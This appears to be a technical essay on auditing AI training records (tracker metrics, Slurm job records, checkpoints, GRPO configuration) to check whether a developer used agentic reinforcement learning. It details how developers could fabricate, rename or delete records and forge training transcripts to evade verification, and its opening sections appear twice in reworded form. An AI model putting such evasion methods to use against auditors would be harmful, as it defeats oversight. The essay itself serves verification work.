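# Experiment logs, job records and checkpoint histories as evidence of how an AI model was trained

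## What records a training run leaves and what an auditor needs from them

Training a large AI model produces routine records. Software plots the model's error during training, a scheduler records which machines ran each job and for how long, and the training program saves copies of the model at intervals so that a crash does not erase weeks of work. Engineers keep these records to find bugs and compare experiments. They may also be an outsider's only account of how the model came to behave as it does.

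Suppose the organisation that trained a model (the developer) declares that the model is a tool, meaning that it answers when asked and was not trained by reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks on its own. An auditor, who may be a regulator, a treaty inspector, a contracted firm or a court's expert, wants to check this claim and has only the developer's records to go on.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a dishonest developer might recognise tests of the finished model and rig the answers, and that behaviour alone does not reveal how a model was trained. A model that helps with something harmful may have lost its safeguards in later training, or may never have had adequate ones. Similarly, more than one kind of training can make a model good at using tools.

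### The kinds of training at issue

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge fixed collection, mostly from the web. Each step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the real text a little more probable.

Supervised fine-tuning continues on a smaller set of example prompts and answers, often written by people. The model learns to imitate the answers.

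Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own responses rather than on example answers. A reward function or a second model scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Agentic RL applies this to multi-step tasks, in which the model calls tools or acts in an environment, receives the result and acts again. One attempt at a task, from prompt to final score, is called a rollout.

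*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the difference between ordinary and agentic RL. In ordinary RL, an episode has one step, in which the model produces a response *a* to a prompt and receives a score *r(a)*. Training maximises the expected score, J = E[r(a)]. In agentic RL, the episode runs over steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step, the model receives partial information about the state *sₜ* of its environment and takes an action *aₜ*, which may be text or a tool call. Training maximises the expected sum of rewards over the episode, J = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less.

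*SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, describes supervised fine-tuning as imitation of trajectories that another model generated. A developer could therefore train one model by agentic RL, keep its successful rollouts, and fine-tune a second model on them. Accurate records of the second model's training would include no RL, even though RL produced the behavior it learned to imitate. An auditor needs to know where the fine-tuning data came from as well as which algorithm the developer ran.

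### The records, one by one

Six kinds of record bear on the question.

| Record | Who or what writes it | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric series, such as loss and reward curves | The training script, usually through an experiment tracker | Every few steps | To spot a failing run and compare runs |
| Configuration file | An engineer, with some fields filled in by software | At launch | To repeat the run |
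| Job record | The cluster's scheduler | As a job queues, starts and ends | To share out machines and account for their use |
| Checkpoint | The training script | At intervals through the run | To resume after a stop, or to use the model |
| Machine telemetry | Monitoring software on each machine | Continuously | To find idle or faulty hardware |
| Engineers' notes | People | When they think of it | To tell colleagues what the team tried and why |

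An experiment tracker is software that stores the metrics, settings and files of training runs. The documentation for one popular tracker, Weights & Biases, teaches the software with an example script that it openly describes as a simulation. The script doesn't train a model. It generates random numbers, shaped so that accuracy rises and loss falls over ten rounds, and sends them to the tracker, which records them as a run. Real training scripts send their metrics with the same function call, so a loss curve by itself proves only that some program sent those numbers.

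The configuration file holds the settings that shaped the run. The Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs*, a handbook page for researchers at Harvard, recommends logging the learning rate, batch size, optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), random seed and dataset version. The tracker automatically records the current version of the code if the run starts inside a code repository, but it doesn't save the code itself unless an administrator has turned that on. The page also advises researchers to commit their changes before launch. An honest researcher who forgets will leave a record of a different version from the one that ran. Some settings and metrics, most clearly a reward curve, show directly that a run used reinforcement learning.

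Job records are useful because they come from a different system than experiment logs, often one controlled by different people. Slurm is a widely used scheduler, and according to its *Accounting and Resource Limits*, administrators can configure it to collect accounting data for every job and job step in a text file or a database. A cluster may run without this accounting. A job record shows which machines a job used and for how long, but not what it computed, beyond any hints in the job's name and command.

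A checkpoint is the largest record and the closest to the model itself. PyTorch, the software library in which many developers train, provides a template that saves the number of the training round, the weights and the optimizer's state. The optimizer's state includes running quantities that training needs to resume properly. Telemetry covers measurements such as how busy each processor was. Engineers' notes are the least uniform of the six records and sometimes the most candid, since only people write down what a run was for.

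Nobody designed these records as evidence. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied 85 GitHub projects in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*. They found that practitioners logged for performance and debugging, and left out the measures an auditor of fairness or privacy would want. The study is only indirect support, because the projects were public and it did not ask about RL, but its findings are consistent with the purposes in the table. *SciCheck* (2026), which proposes a system for verifying training, claims that most existing integrity tools check the data rather than the training process, and that none produces a record an outsider can audit independently.

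### Four properties, four failures

An auditor needs each record to be authentic, meaning that it came from the source named on it. A supposed scheduler entry, for example, should have come from the scheduler. Each record should also have been true when written and unaltered since, and the set of records should be complete.

A record can have some of these properties and lack others. The "jolly-haze-4" run is an authentic tracker record, unaltered and with no entries missing, but no training took place. Routine administration can also make a record inaccurate without any intent to deceive. Slurm's accounting database sometimes loses track of a job and continues to list it as active. Administrators can run a command to "fix" these entries. The command sets the end time to the latest of the job's start, eligible and submit times and marks the job as completed. A job that ran for three days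 can then appear to have ended as soon as it started.

Fabrication and alteration are two of the four ways a developer can make the records misleading. Fabrication means producing a record of something that did not happen, such as a supervised fine-tuning run invented to account for chip time that RL consumed. The developer can write the log afterwards and backdate it, which makes it inauthentic, or have a script send invented numbers to a real tracker in real time, which produces an authentic record with false contents. Alteration means changing a real record. This can be as simple as changing a run's name, which Weights & Biases lets users do after the run has started.

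Records can be incomplete because someone deleted them or never made them, and the two leave different traces. Deleting a run from the tracker may leave a job record with no matching metrics, or a checkpoint with no parent. If someone trains with the tracker switched off, the tracker will show no gap, and only a system outside that person's control, such as the scheduler or an electricity meter, would still show that the machines were busy. Deletion is also easy to excuse, because a single checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes of costly storage.

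Completeness is the hardest property to establish, and the declaration "no agentic RL" depends on it more than on the others. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, and can give a credible account of what one team did, but cannot easily show that no other team is doing the forbidden work. Their partial remedy is to track computing power. If the total is known, then the more of it the developer's declared and verified activities account for, the less remains for anything undeclared.

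I find no way around that logic in the lists of what a developer ought to keep.

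## What records a training run leaves and what an auditor needs from them

Training a large AI model routinely produces records. Software plots the model's error during training, a scheduler logs which machines ran each job and for how long, and the training program saves copies of the model at intervals so that a crash does not erase weeks of work. Engineers keep these records to find bugs and compare experiments. The records may also be an outsider's only account of how the model came to behave as it does.

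Suppose a developer, meaning the organisation that trained a model, declares that the model is a tool that answers when someone asks, and that nobody trained it by reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks on its own. An auditor wants to check this claim but has only the developer's records. The auditor may be a regulator, a treaty inspector, a contracted firm or a court's expert.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a dishonest developer might recognise an auditor's tests of a finished model and rig the answers, and that a model's behaviour alone does not reveal how it was trained. For example, a model that helps with something harmful may have lost its safeguards in later training, or may never have had adequate ones. Similarly, more than one kind of training can make a model skilled with tools.

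### The kinds of training at issue

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge fixed collection, mostly from the web. Each step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the real text a little more probable.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training the model on a smaller set of example prompts and answers, often written by people, so that it learns to imitate the answers.

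Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own responses, so it needs no example answers. A reward function or a second model scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Agentic RL applies this to multi-step tasks, in which the model calls tools or acts in an environment, sees what happened and acts again. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from prompt to final score.

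*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the difference between the older kind of RL and agentic RL. In the older kind, an episode has one step, in which the model receives a prompt and gives a response *a*, which gets a score *r(a)*. Training maximises the expected score, J = E[r(a)]. In agentic RL, an episode runs over steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the model sees part of the state *sₜ* of its environment and takes an action *aₜ*, which may be text or a tool call. Training maximises the expected sum of rewards over the episode, J = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less.

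*SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, describes supervised fine-tuning as imitation of trajectories that another model generated. A developer could therefore train one model by agentic RL, keep its successful rollouts, and fine-tune a second model on them. Accurate records of the second model's training would show no RL, even though RL produced the behavior it learned to imitate. So an auditor has to ask where the fine-tuning data came from as well as which algorithm the developer ran.

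*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes monitoring large training runs through the chips they run on. It lists the fraction of steps trained by RL among the properties a verifier could determine. To do so, the verifier would need the run's true settings.

### The records, one by one

Six kinds of record bear on the question.

| Record | Who or what writes it | When | Purpose |
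|---|---|---|---|
| Metric series, such as loss and reward curves | The training script, usually through an experiment tracker | Every few steps | To spot a failing run and compare runs |
| Configuration file | An engineer; software adds some fields | At launch | To repeat the run |
| Job record | The cluster's scheduler | As a job queues, starts and ends | To share out machines and account for their use |
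| Checkpoint | The training script | At intervals through the run | To resume after a stop, or to use the model |
| Machine telemetry | Monitoring software on each machine | Continuously | To find idle or faulty hardware |
| Engineers' notes | People | When they think of it | To tell colleagues what the team tried and why |

An experiment tracker is software that stores the metrics, settings and files of training runs. The documentation for Weights & Biases, a popular tracker, teaches the software with a script that openly simulates a training run without training a model. The script draws random numbers, adjusts them so that accuracy rises and loss falls over ten rounds, and sends them to the tracker, which records them as a run named "jolly-haze-4". A real run sends its metrics with the same function call, so a loss curve by itself proves only that some program sent those numbers.

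The configuration file holds the settings that shaped the run. The Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs*, a handbook page for researchers at Harvard, recommends logging the learning rate, batch size, optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), random seed and dataset version. W&B, the experiment tracker, automatically records the current code version if the run starts inside a code repository, but it saves the code itself only if an administrator has enabled that. The page also advises researchers to commit their changes before launch. If someone forgets, the recorded version differs from the code that ran, so a mismatch can be an honest mistake. Some settings and metrics show directly that a run used reinforcement learning, and a reward curve is the clearest example.

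Job records are a useful check on experiment logs because they come from a different system, often controlled by different people. Slurm is a widely used scheduler, and according to Slurm's *Accounting and Resource Limits*, administrators can configure it to collect accounting data for every job and every step within a job, but a cluster may run without this accounting. A job record shows which machines a job used and for how long, but not what it computed, apart from any hints in the job's name.

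A checkpoint is the largest record and the closest to the model itself. PyTorch, a software library that many developers use for training, provides a template for saving the number of the training round, the weights and the optimizer's state. That state includes running quantities that training needs to resume properly. Telemetry covers measurements such as how busy each processor was. Engineers' notes are the least uniform of the six kinds of record and sometimes the most candid, since only people write down what a run was for.

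Nobody designed experiment logs, job records or checkpoint histories as evidence. For *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 GitHub projects. They found that practitioners commonly logged performance but left out the measures that an auditor of fairness or privacy would want. This support is indirect because the projects were public and the study did not cover RL.

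### Four properties, four failures

An auditor needs each record to be authentic, meaning that it came from the source named on it. For example, a scheduler entry should have come from the scheduler. Each record should also have been true when written and unaltered since, and the set of records should be complete.

A record can have some of these properties without the others. The "jolly-haze-4" run is an authentic, unaltered tracker record with no entries missing, but no training took place. Slurm's job records can also be wrong without anyone intending to deceive. Sometimes its accounting database never receives a job's end time. An administrator can use a Slurm option to "fix" these entries, which marks the job as completed and sets its end time to the latest of its start, eligible and submit times, so a job that ran for three days can appear to have ended the moment it began.

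A developer who wants the records to mislead has four options, two of which are fabrication and alteration. Fabrication means producing a record of something that did not happen, such as a fictitious supervised fine-tuning run to account for chip time that was used for RL. The developer can write the log afterwards with false dates, which makes it inauthentic, or have a script send invented numbers to a real tracker in real time, which produces an authentic record with false contents. Alteration means changing a real record. The change can be as small as renaming a run, which Weights & Biases lets users do after the run has started.

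Deleting a run and never recording it both make the records incomplete, but they leave different traces. Deleting a run from the tracker may leave a gap, such as a job record with no matching metrics or a checkpoint with no parent. If someone trains with the tracker switched off, it shows no such gap, and only a system outside that person's control, such as the scheduler or an electricity meter, would still show that the machines were busy. Someone who deletes checkpoints can also cite storage costs as an excuse, since a single checkpoint may take up terabytes, as Shavit notes.

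The declaration "no agentic RL" depends most on completeness, which is the hardest property to establish. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, and can give a credible account of what one team did, but cannot easily show that no other team is doing the forbidden work. The paper's partial remedy is to account for computing power, which is finite. If the total is known, then the more of it the declared and verified activities account for, the less remains for anything undeclared. The remainder may still be enough for agentic RL, which starts from an existing model and can need far less computing than the pretraining did.

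Better record-keeping is of limited help in finding runs that a developer has not reported. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer should record about a run: data versions, code, software environment, hyperparameters, hardware, start and end times, and a checksum of the logs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the lineage of released checkpoints and the approvals for starting large training runs. Nearly every item describes a run that the developer has chosen to report. The approvals come closest to a count of runs, but they would miss any run started without approval.

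### Three kinds of developer

How suspicious an auditor should be of the records depends on who kept them. A careless developer's engineers forget to commit code and leave default settings unchanged, but they don't mean to deceive anyone. Even the Weights & Biases page contains an error, where one script logs a loss of 0.1 but the summary below it gives 0.5. Honest archives contain many such mismatches, and an auditor who treats every one as fraud will accuse innocent people.

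Shavit builds his scheme around a "covert adversary", a developer that will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant. Harack and colleagues trace the idea to a 2007 cryptography paper by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Imperfect evidence may be enough to deter such a developer if it creates a fair chance of exposure. But a covert adversary can pass for a careless developer, since a missing log looks the same whether someone lost it or destroyed it. Shavit would treat refusal to cooperate with verification as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit. That seems fair only if a rule already specified which records the developer had to keep.

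A state with large resources can tamper with hardware, software and the supply chain. It can also compel several firms to lend chips to one secret run, so that each firm's share looks small, and it may spend more on a forgery than the original training cost. Records kept entirely within such a state's territory and on its own machines therefore deserve little weight without some outside check.

### The training transcript

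Shavit gave the standard definition of a full account of a run, called a training transcript. It is the triple T = {M, D, W}. M holds the settings needed to reproduce the run, including the hyperparameters, random seed and loss function. D is the training data in the exact order of use. W is a series of checkpoints W₀, Wₖ, W₂ₖ and so on, spaced *k* steps apart. He adapted the idea from "proof of learning", a method that lets someone who trained a model show that it is theirs.

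The transcript is useful to an auditor because M and D nearly determine the final weights. Shavit thinks it plausible, though he has not proved it, that a developer would struggle to find a second legitimate transcript ending in exactly the same weights. If so, a developer who must produce a legitimate transcript for its weights has to reveal how it trained them.

A developer can still hand over a false transcript. In the crudest forgery Shavit's paper describes, the developer claims that the weights are the random starting point and that no training has happened yet. In a subtler one, the developer reports a long run as several short ones, each "initialized" with the final weights of the one before. This could let a developer present a model fresh from agentic RL as the starting point of an innocent fine-tuning run. Repeating the whole run to check the transcript would take as much compute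 as the original, and the auditor could not expect an exact match, because small hardware differences make identical runs drift apart.

Shavit therefore defines the requirements for a good checking procedure. It should accept true transcripts with high probability. It is *J*-efficient if it takes at most *J* computing time, and *F*-hard if a forger using less than *F* computing time has at most a set probability of getting it to accept a transcript that differs substantially from the true one in data or settings. An auditor wants a small *J* and a very large *F*. He left constructing such a procedure as an open problem. Even a perfect one would verify only the runs it examined, and Shavit says that publishing transcripts would not prove a company had trained no undisclosed models.

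He also suggests that developers commit to M and D before training starts, when they cannot yet know which weights will result. This is difficult for online RL, where the model generates its own data during training. A developer that says it used only supervised fine-tuning does not have this problem, so it has less excuse for refusing.

### Hashes and signatures

A developer can commit to the contents of a log without revealing them by giving an auditor the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed with a public formula. One common formula, SHA-256, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello", with a capital, into one beginning 185f8db3. Changing one reward value in a log of a million lines also changes the hash. An auditor who received the hash in March can compute it again from the log in September to check whether the file has changed, though not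 what changed. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the log, or construct a different log that matches it.

A digital signature links a record to whoever signed it. The signer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Suppose the scheduler's server hashes each job record and signs the hash. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact record. If someone edits the record afterwards, the signature no longer matches it. In Shavit's design, the chip itself hashes a snapshot of the weights and signs the hash. Merkle trees and other methods can efficiently cover many files with one hash.

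Hashing or signing a false record does not make it true, and the protection each offers depends on who holds the hash or the signing key. A developer with the signing key can sign a forged log as easily as a real one. If nobody outside received the hash at the time, the developer can change the log and hash it again. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that hashes and signs files during training, so that a verifier can later upload a dataset or model and check it against the signed list. The system records only jobs that engineers submit through it, not jobs they run elsewhere.

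## Signs of reinforcement learning in metrics and configuration files

A run's metrics and configuration file need interpreting even when an auditor has no reason to doubt them. To tell whether they come from RL, and whether the model was learning to act as an agent, the auditor has to know what the training program does in each step and which numbers it records.

### One step of RL and what it logs

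Many open agent runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm first published in a paper on mathematical reasoning. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a manual page for the open library TRL, explains each step of the algorithm.

The program takes a batch of prompts and has the model write several responses to each, eight by default. It logs their average length and the share that reached the length limit. A reward function scores every response, and the program logs the mean score as `reward`. The reward curve is a plot of this mean over the run.

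Next, the program turns scores into advantages, which measure how much better a response did than the others to the same prompt. If the G responses to a prompt have rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose two of eight responses pass a test and score 1, while the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores for that prompt. TRL logs how often this happens as `frac_reward_zero_std`. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no groups of scored responses, so this metric doesn't apply to it.

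The program then adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce the loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ [ min( ρᵢₜ Âᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Âᵢ ) − β Dᵢₜ ]

The sums run over the responses i and the tokens t (words or parts of words) in each response. N is the total number of tokens. The ratio ρᵢₜ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model as it was when it wrote the response. Making the tokens of good responses more likely reduces the loss. The clip function keeps ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. With ε at its default of 0.2, once a token in a good response has become 20% more likely, raising its probability more doesn't reduce the loss any further. The clip fraction is the share of tokens that reach such a limit.

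The last term penalises drift from the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before RL. TRL estimates the drift at each token as D = x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the current model's. D is zero if the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The average of D over all tokens estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and β sets its weight. Many programs also log entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one.

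The loss is a poor guide to progress. By default, TRL makes one update per batch, so the model it updates is the one that wrote the responses. That makes every ρ equal to 1 and the clip fraction zero. The loss also stays close to zero, because the advantages within each group add up to zero, but the model still learns because the slope of the loss is not zero. *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a forum post, describes a run in which the loss stays at zero while the reward and the gradient norm (the size of that slope) are nonzero.

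GRPO is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO clips its updates in the same way but estimates advantages with a second network, the critic, which learns to predict rewards. A PPO log therefore also includes the critic's prediction error.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on fixed example answers. The loss for each token in an answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The main curve in the log is the average of this loss, which normally falls. Supervised and reinforcement learning logs both include learning rate, gradient norm and token counts, and some supervised programs also log entropy or the share of tokens the model predicted correctly. Because plain supervised training doesn't sample responses and score them, its log has no advantages or clip fraction, and the program generates text only in occasional tests.

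### The same settings in three libraries

Two other open libraries document the same step under different names. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明* is a Chinese-language list of settings and metrics, last updated in July 2026, and OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* covers command-line options. The table gives defaults in brackets and omits the prefix `actor_rollout_ref.` from verl's `actor` and `rollout` keys.

| Setting | TRL | verl | OpenRLHF |
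|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | `num_generations` (8) | `rollout.n` (1) | `--rollout.n_samples_per_prompt` |
| Clip limit ε | `epsilon` (0.2) | `actor.clip_ratio` (0.2) | `--actor.eps_clip` (0.2) |
| Weight on drift β | `beta` (0) | `actor.kl_loss_coef` (0.001, but only if `actor.use_kl_loss` is on) | `--algo.kl.init_coef` (0.01) |
| Reward function | `reward_funcs`, in the script | `reward.custom_reward_function.path` | `--reward.remote_url` |
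| Tools or environment | `tools` or `environment_factory`, in the script | `rollout.multi_turn.tool_config_path` | `--train.agent_func_path` |
| Limit on turns | `max_tool_calling_iterations` (no limit) | `rollout.multi_turn.max_assistant_turns` (not set) | In the agent's own code |

These defaults can explain why a metric or run is missing. TRL logs KL divergence only if β is above zero, so an RL run with default settings has no KL curve. TRL also doesn't send metrics to a tracker unless the engineer chooses one, whereas verl sends them to Weights & Biases by default. A TRL run may therefore be absent from the tracker because of a default setting, not because someone tried to hide it.

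TRL also takes its tools and environments from the training script, not from its configuration object. Two runs can have identical configuration files even though one trains a model to answer maths questions and the other to operate a computer. An auditor who asks only for the configuration file could miss the difference.

Labels can mislead unintentionally. verl logs the mean reward as `critic/rewards/mean`, even in runs with no critic. Its default experiment name is `gsm8k`, after a set of school maths problems, and an agent run will keep that name if the engineer forgets to change it. OpenRLHF starts RL training with a program named `train_ppo_ray`, even when the engineer selects an algorithm other than PPO.

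Names also change between versions. OpenRLHF reorganised its options in version 0.10.2, which no longer accepts old ones such as `--remote_rm_url`. verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* uses the older key `tools_config_file` for what is now `tool_config_path`. The auditor should compare each file with the manual for the version the developer says it used. If a configuration file uses names that did not exist on its stated date, the developer needs to explain why.

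### Signs of an agent

Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes an agentic rollout in TRL as a loop that runs until the model stops calling tools or reaches the length limit. The reward function then reads the score from the environment.

A count of turns is the most direct sign of this loop. verl logs `num_turns/mean` only for multi-turn runs and `tool_call_counts/mean` only when there are tool calls to count. *Training Metrics*, from the open library RLinf, lists `env/episode_len`, the number of steps taken in the environment. TRL's documented metrics include no turn count. Its length metrics also exclude text from tools, so a coding agent that issues short commands and reads long files may seem to produce short responses. The time per step gives a better idea of how much work each rollout involved.

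Tool errors, such as malformed calls and commands that fail, are another sign. Neither TRL nor verl documents a standard metric for them, so the auditor would need saved rollouts or the logs of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent's commands run. These records may not exist. TRL logs sample responses only if the engineer turns on `log_completions`, and verl saves rollouts only if the engineer specifies a folder for them.

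Environment names often reveal what a model was trained to do. rLLM's *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example* prints the script for training DeepSWE, an open coding agent. The script imports classes named `SWEAgent` and `SWEEnv`, where SWE stands for software engineering, and loads a dataset named `R2E_Gym_Subset`. rLLM also describes machines with more than six terabytes of disk each, to hold thousands of container images (packaged copies of a code project and the software it needs). According to *DeepSWE Preview*, the loss calculation excludes rollouts that fill the context window, run out of steps or exceed 20 minutes of generation. Patel, Wu and colleagues made the dataset, code and training logs public in *DeepSWE*, so auditors can see what an honest log of agentic RL looks like.

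The word "agent" alone is weak evidence of multi-turn training. OpenRLHF sends every RL run through what it calls an agent pipeline, including runs with one response per prompt. verl's `default_agent_loop` setting defaults to `single_turn_agent`. A sandbox is also ambiguous, because verl lists one among its reward settings, where it may only test code from a single response.

The agent may also run outside the training program, which then need not list any tools. In one experiment, *AgentWorld* (2026) used Codex, a coding agent, as a black box, with a gateway server passing Codex's requests to the small model being trained. RL raised the model's success rate on software tasks from 5% to between 13% and 16%. *ProRL Agent* (2026) similarly treats rollouts as a separate service. In these cases, an auditor needs records from both the outside service and the trainer.

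### Reading a published run

NVIDIA has published the settings it used to train Nemotron 3 Super, an open model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* lists three main stages of RL: tasks with checkable answers, software engineering, and human feedback with a penalty for long answers. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)* covers the software engineering stage, which has two parts. Both parts use 64 machines with 512 GPUs in total, a learning rate of one millionth and a KL penalty of zero, so a quick reader might take them for the same kind of training.

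Stage 2.1 is RL on a single step of tool use. The program checks the model's response to each coding problem against a known answer, and each batch contains 64 prompts with 16 responses each, or 1,024 responses. Each episode has only one step, so this is not agentic RL under Zhang and colleagues' formal definition. It still teaches a skill that agents need, so a developer could truthfully declare "single-turn RL only" even though the training made its model better at calling tools.

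The settings for Stage 2.2 read as follows:

- "Generation nodes: 32 (colocated=false)" means that half the machines do nothing but produce rollouts. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset has no need for them.
- "Prompts/step: 16", "Generations/prompt: 32" and "Batch size: 512" fit together, since 16 × 32 = 512. The model attempts each task 32 times, which gives the groups that GRPO needs.
- "Max sequence length: 196,608" leaves room for a long transcript of commands and results. Training on long documents would also need a high limit.
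- "KL penalty: 0" explains why a KL curve might be missing.
- "Agent max turns: 200", "Agent concurrency: 768" and "Agent timeout: 3,600s" have no counterpart in the Stage 2.1 settings. They allow up to 200 turns and an hour per rollout, with hundreds of agents working at once.

The rest of the page confirms this reading. Each rollout starts a container with a code project, runs the OpenHands coding agent inside it, and tests the resulting patch. The reward has two possible values, depending on the test results. NVIDIA also blocks commands such as `killall`, because an agent that issued one could shut down the training processes on the same machine. A model that only writes answers would probably not need that safeguard.

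NVIDIA's *Two-Stage SWE RL for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking* shows the training curves from a similar two-stage run on another model. In the first stage, the reward climbed from about 0.2 to about 0.55 over 250 steps. In the second, the reward rose while the average number of turns fell, because the model learned to fix problems with fewer actions, so an auditor who expected agent training to produce longer rollouts would misread this log.

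Genuine training curves may also be joined from several segments. The coding-agent training run in *FC-SWE* (2026) resumed several times under new scheduler allocations, and the published curves join segments covering steps 1–36, 37–50, 51–67 and 68–84. In the original logs, the step count restarts with each allocation. A restarted count is therefore not proof of tampering, but the auditor should ask for every segment.

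The table brings together the main signs and the explanations that an honest developer might give for each.

| Sign | Where it appears | What it supports | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward that rises during the run | Tracker metrics | RL of some kind | Test scores from supervised training; a "reward" computed in preference optimisation |
| Several scored responses per prompt | Configuration file, saved rollouts | GRPO or a similar algorithm | Repeated sampling to test a finished model |
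| Share of prompts whose responses all score alike | Tracker metrics | GRPO or a similar algorithm | Filtering out tasks that are too easy or too hard |
| Clip fraction | Tracker metrics | PPO, GRPO or a relative | Few, but zero is normal in some RL runs |
| KL divergence | Tracker metrics | RL with a reference model | Training a model to match another model's predictions |
| Entropy or response length | Tracker metrics | Little by itself | Supervised programs can log both |
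| Turns or tool calls per rollout | Tracker metrics, turn limits | Agentic RL, if a reward is also present | Tests of a finished agent; conversations without tools |
| Agent or environment names | Scripts, dataset names, configuration file | Agentic RL | Library terms and defaults; code that nobody ran |
| Sandbox timeouts and tool errors | Sandbox logs, saved rollouts | Rollouts in an environment | Tests of code from single responses |

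One entry from this table is rarely enough to establish agentic RL, but a turn count, a rising reward and repeated weight updates in the same run together are strong evidence of it.

### Hard cases

RL from human feedback is a form of RL. A reward model trained on people's preferences typically scores a chat model's answers, so the log can include a reward curve, KL divergence and a clip fraction. Such a log is consistent with a declaration of "no agentic RL" if the rollouts involve no tools and no environment. But the log covers only one run, and a model can go through both human-feedback RL and agentic RL, as Nemotron 3 Super did. The developer of a similar model could cite the human-feedback log as the explanation for every reward curve an auditor finds.

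Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses, one of which someone has marked as better. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, and the model generates nothing during training. DPO software may still plot a "reward", which it calculates from the model's own probabilities. Engineers disagree on how to classify DPO. OpenRLHF lists it under supervised methods, but *Nemotron Training Recipes*, a personal wiki and therefore a weak source, lists it within the RL stage of the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano. Its purpose there was to reduce "tool hallucination", so DPO can also shape how a model uses tools.

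In rejection sampling, the model attempts tasks, the developer discards the failures, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate its successes. The fine-tuning log looks ordinary, but the mathematics is close to RL. Hugging Face gives the formula for REINFORCE, one of the simplest RL algorithms, which weights the gradient of log π(y|x) for each response y by its reward R. If R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the failures drop out, leaving the gradient for supervised fine-tuning on the successes. A developer who repeats the cycle of attempts, selection and fine-tuning is training the model to score higher, even if the runs are logged as supervised fine-tuning.

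How much capability RL adds varies. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model fine-tuned by rejection sampling solved 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and RL raised this to 39%. This suggests that RL added a great deal, although the model was already a working agent before RL training produced a reward curve.

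*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes training a model online on 767 software tasks, with up to 100 turns per attempt, a container for each task and an environment that evaluates the patch. The training records would contain most of the agentic signs in the table, even though the paper labels the method "Without RL". A developer using this method could therefore deny agentic RL in good faith, so a rule meant to cover autonomous agents should mention training on agent rollouts as well as RL.

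Fine-tuning on another agent's transcripts leaves no reward curve. It is also harder to detect, because the developer may have run the other agent months earlier or obtained the transcripts from someone else. The signs are in the training data, which contains long sequences of commands alternating with their results, and perhaps the test scores used to select them. The software alone doesn't show which method was used, since the rLLM library, for example, supports supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training one model to match another) as well as the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO.

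### What survives renaming

A developer can rename almost anything in these records. TRL builds the name of each reward metric from the name of the reward function, so renaming the function also renames the curve. Hugging Face and OpenRLHF both let a reward function log extra numbers under any label, and the examples in both manuals use "accuracy". An auditor may therefore find a reward curve under a name that suggests supervised training.

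The relations between the numbers are harder to disguise than their labels. If 512 rollouts each score 0 or 1, and the program averages over all of them, every value on the resulting curve is a multiple of 1/512, whatever the curve is called. A loss that stays near zero while the gradient norm does not is common in GRPO but would be odd in supervised fine-tuning. A developer could fabricate the numbers instead of relabeling them, but tests of the noise in a curve may detect this.

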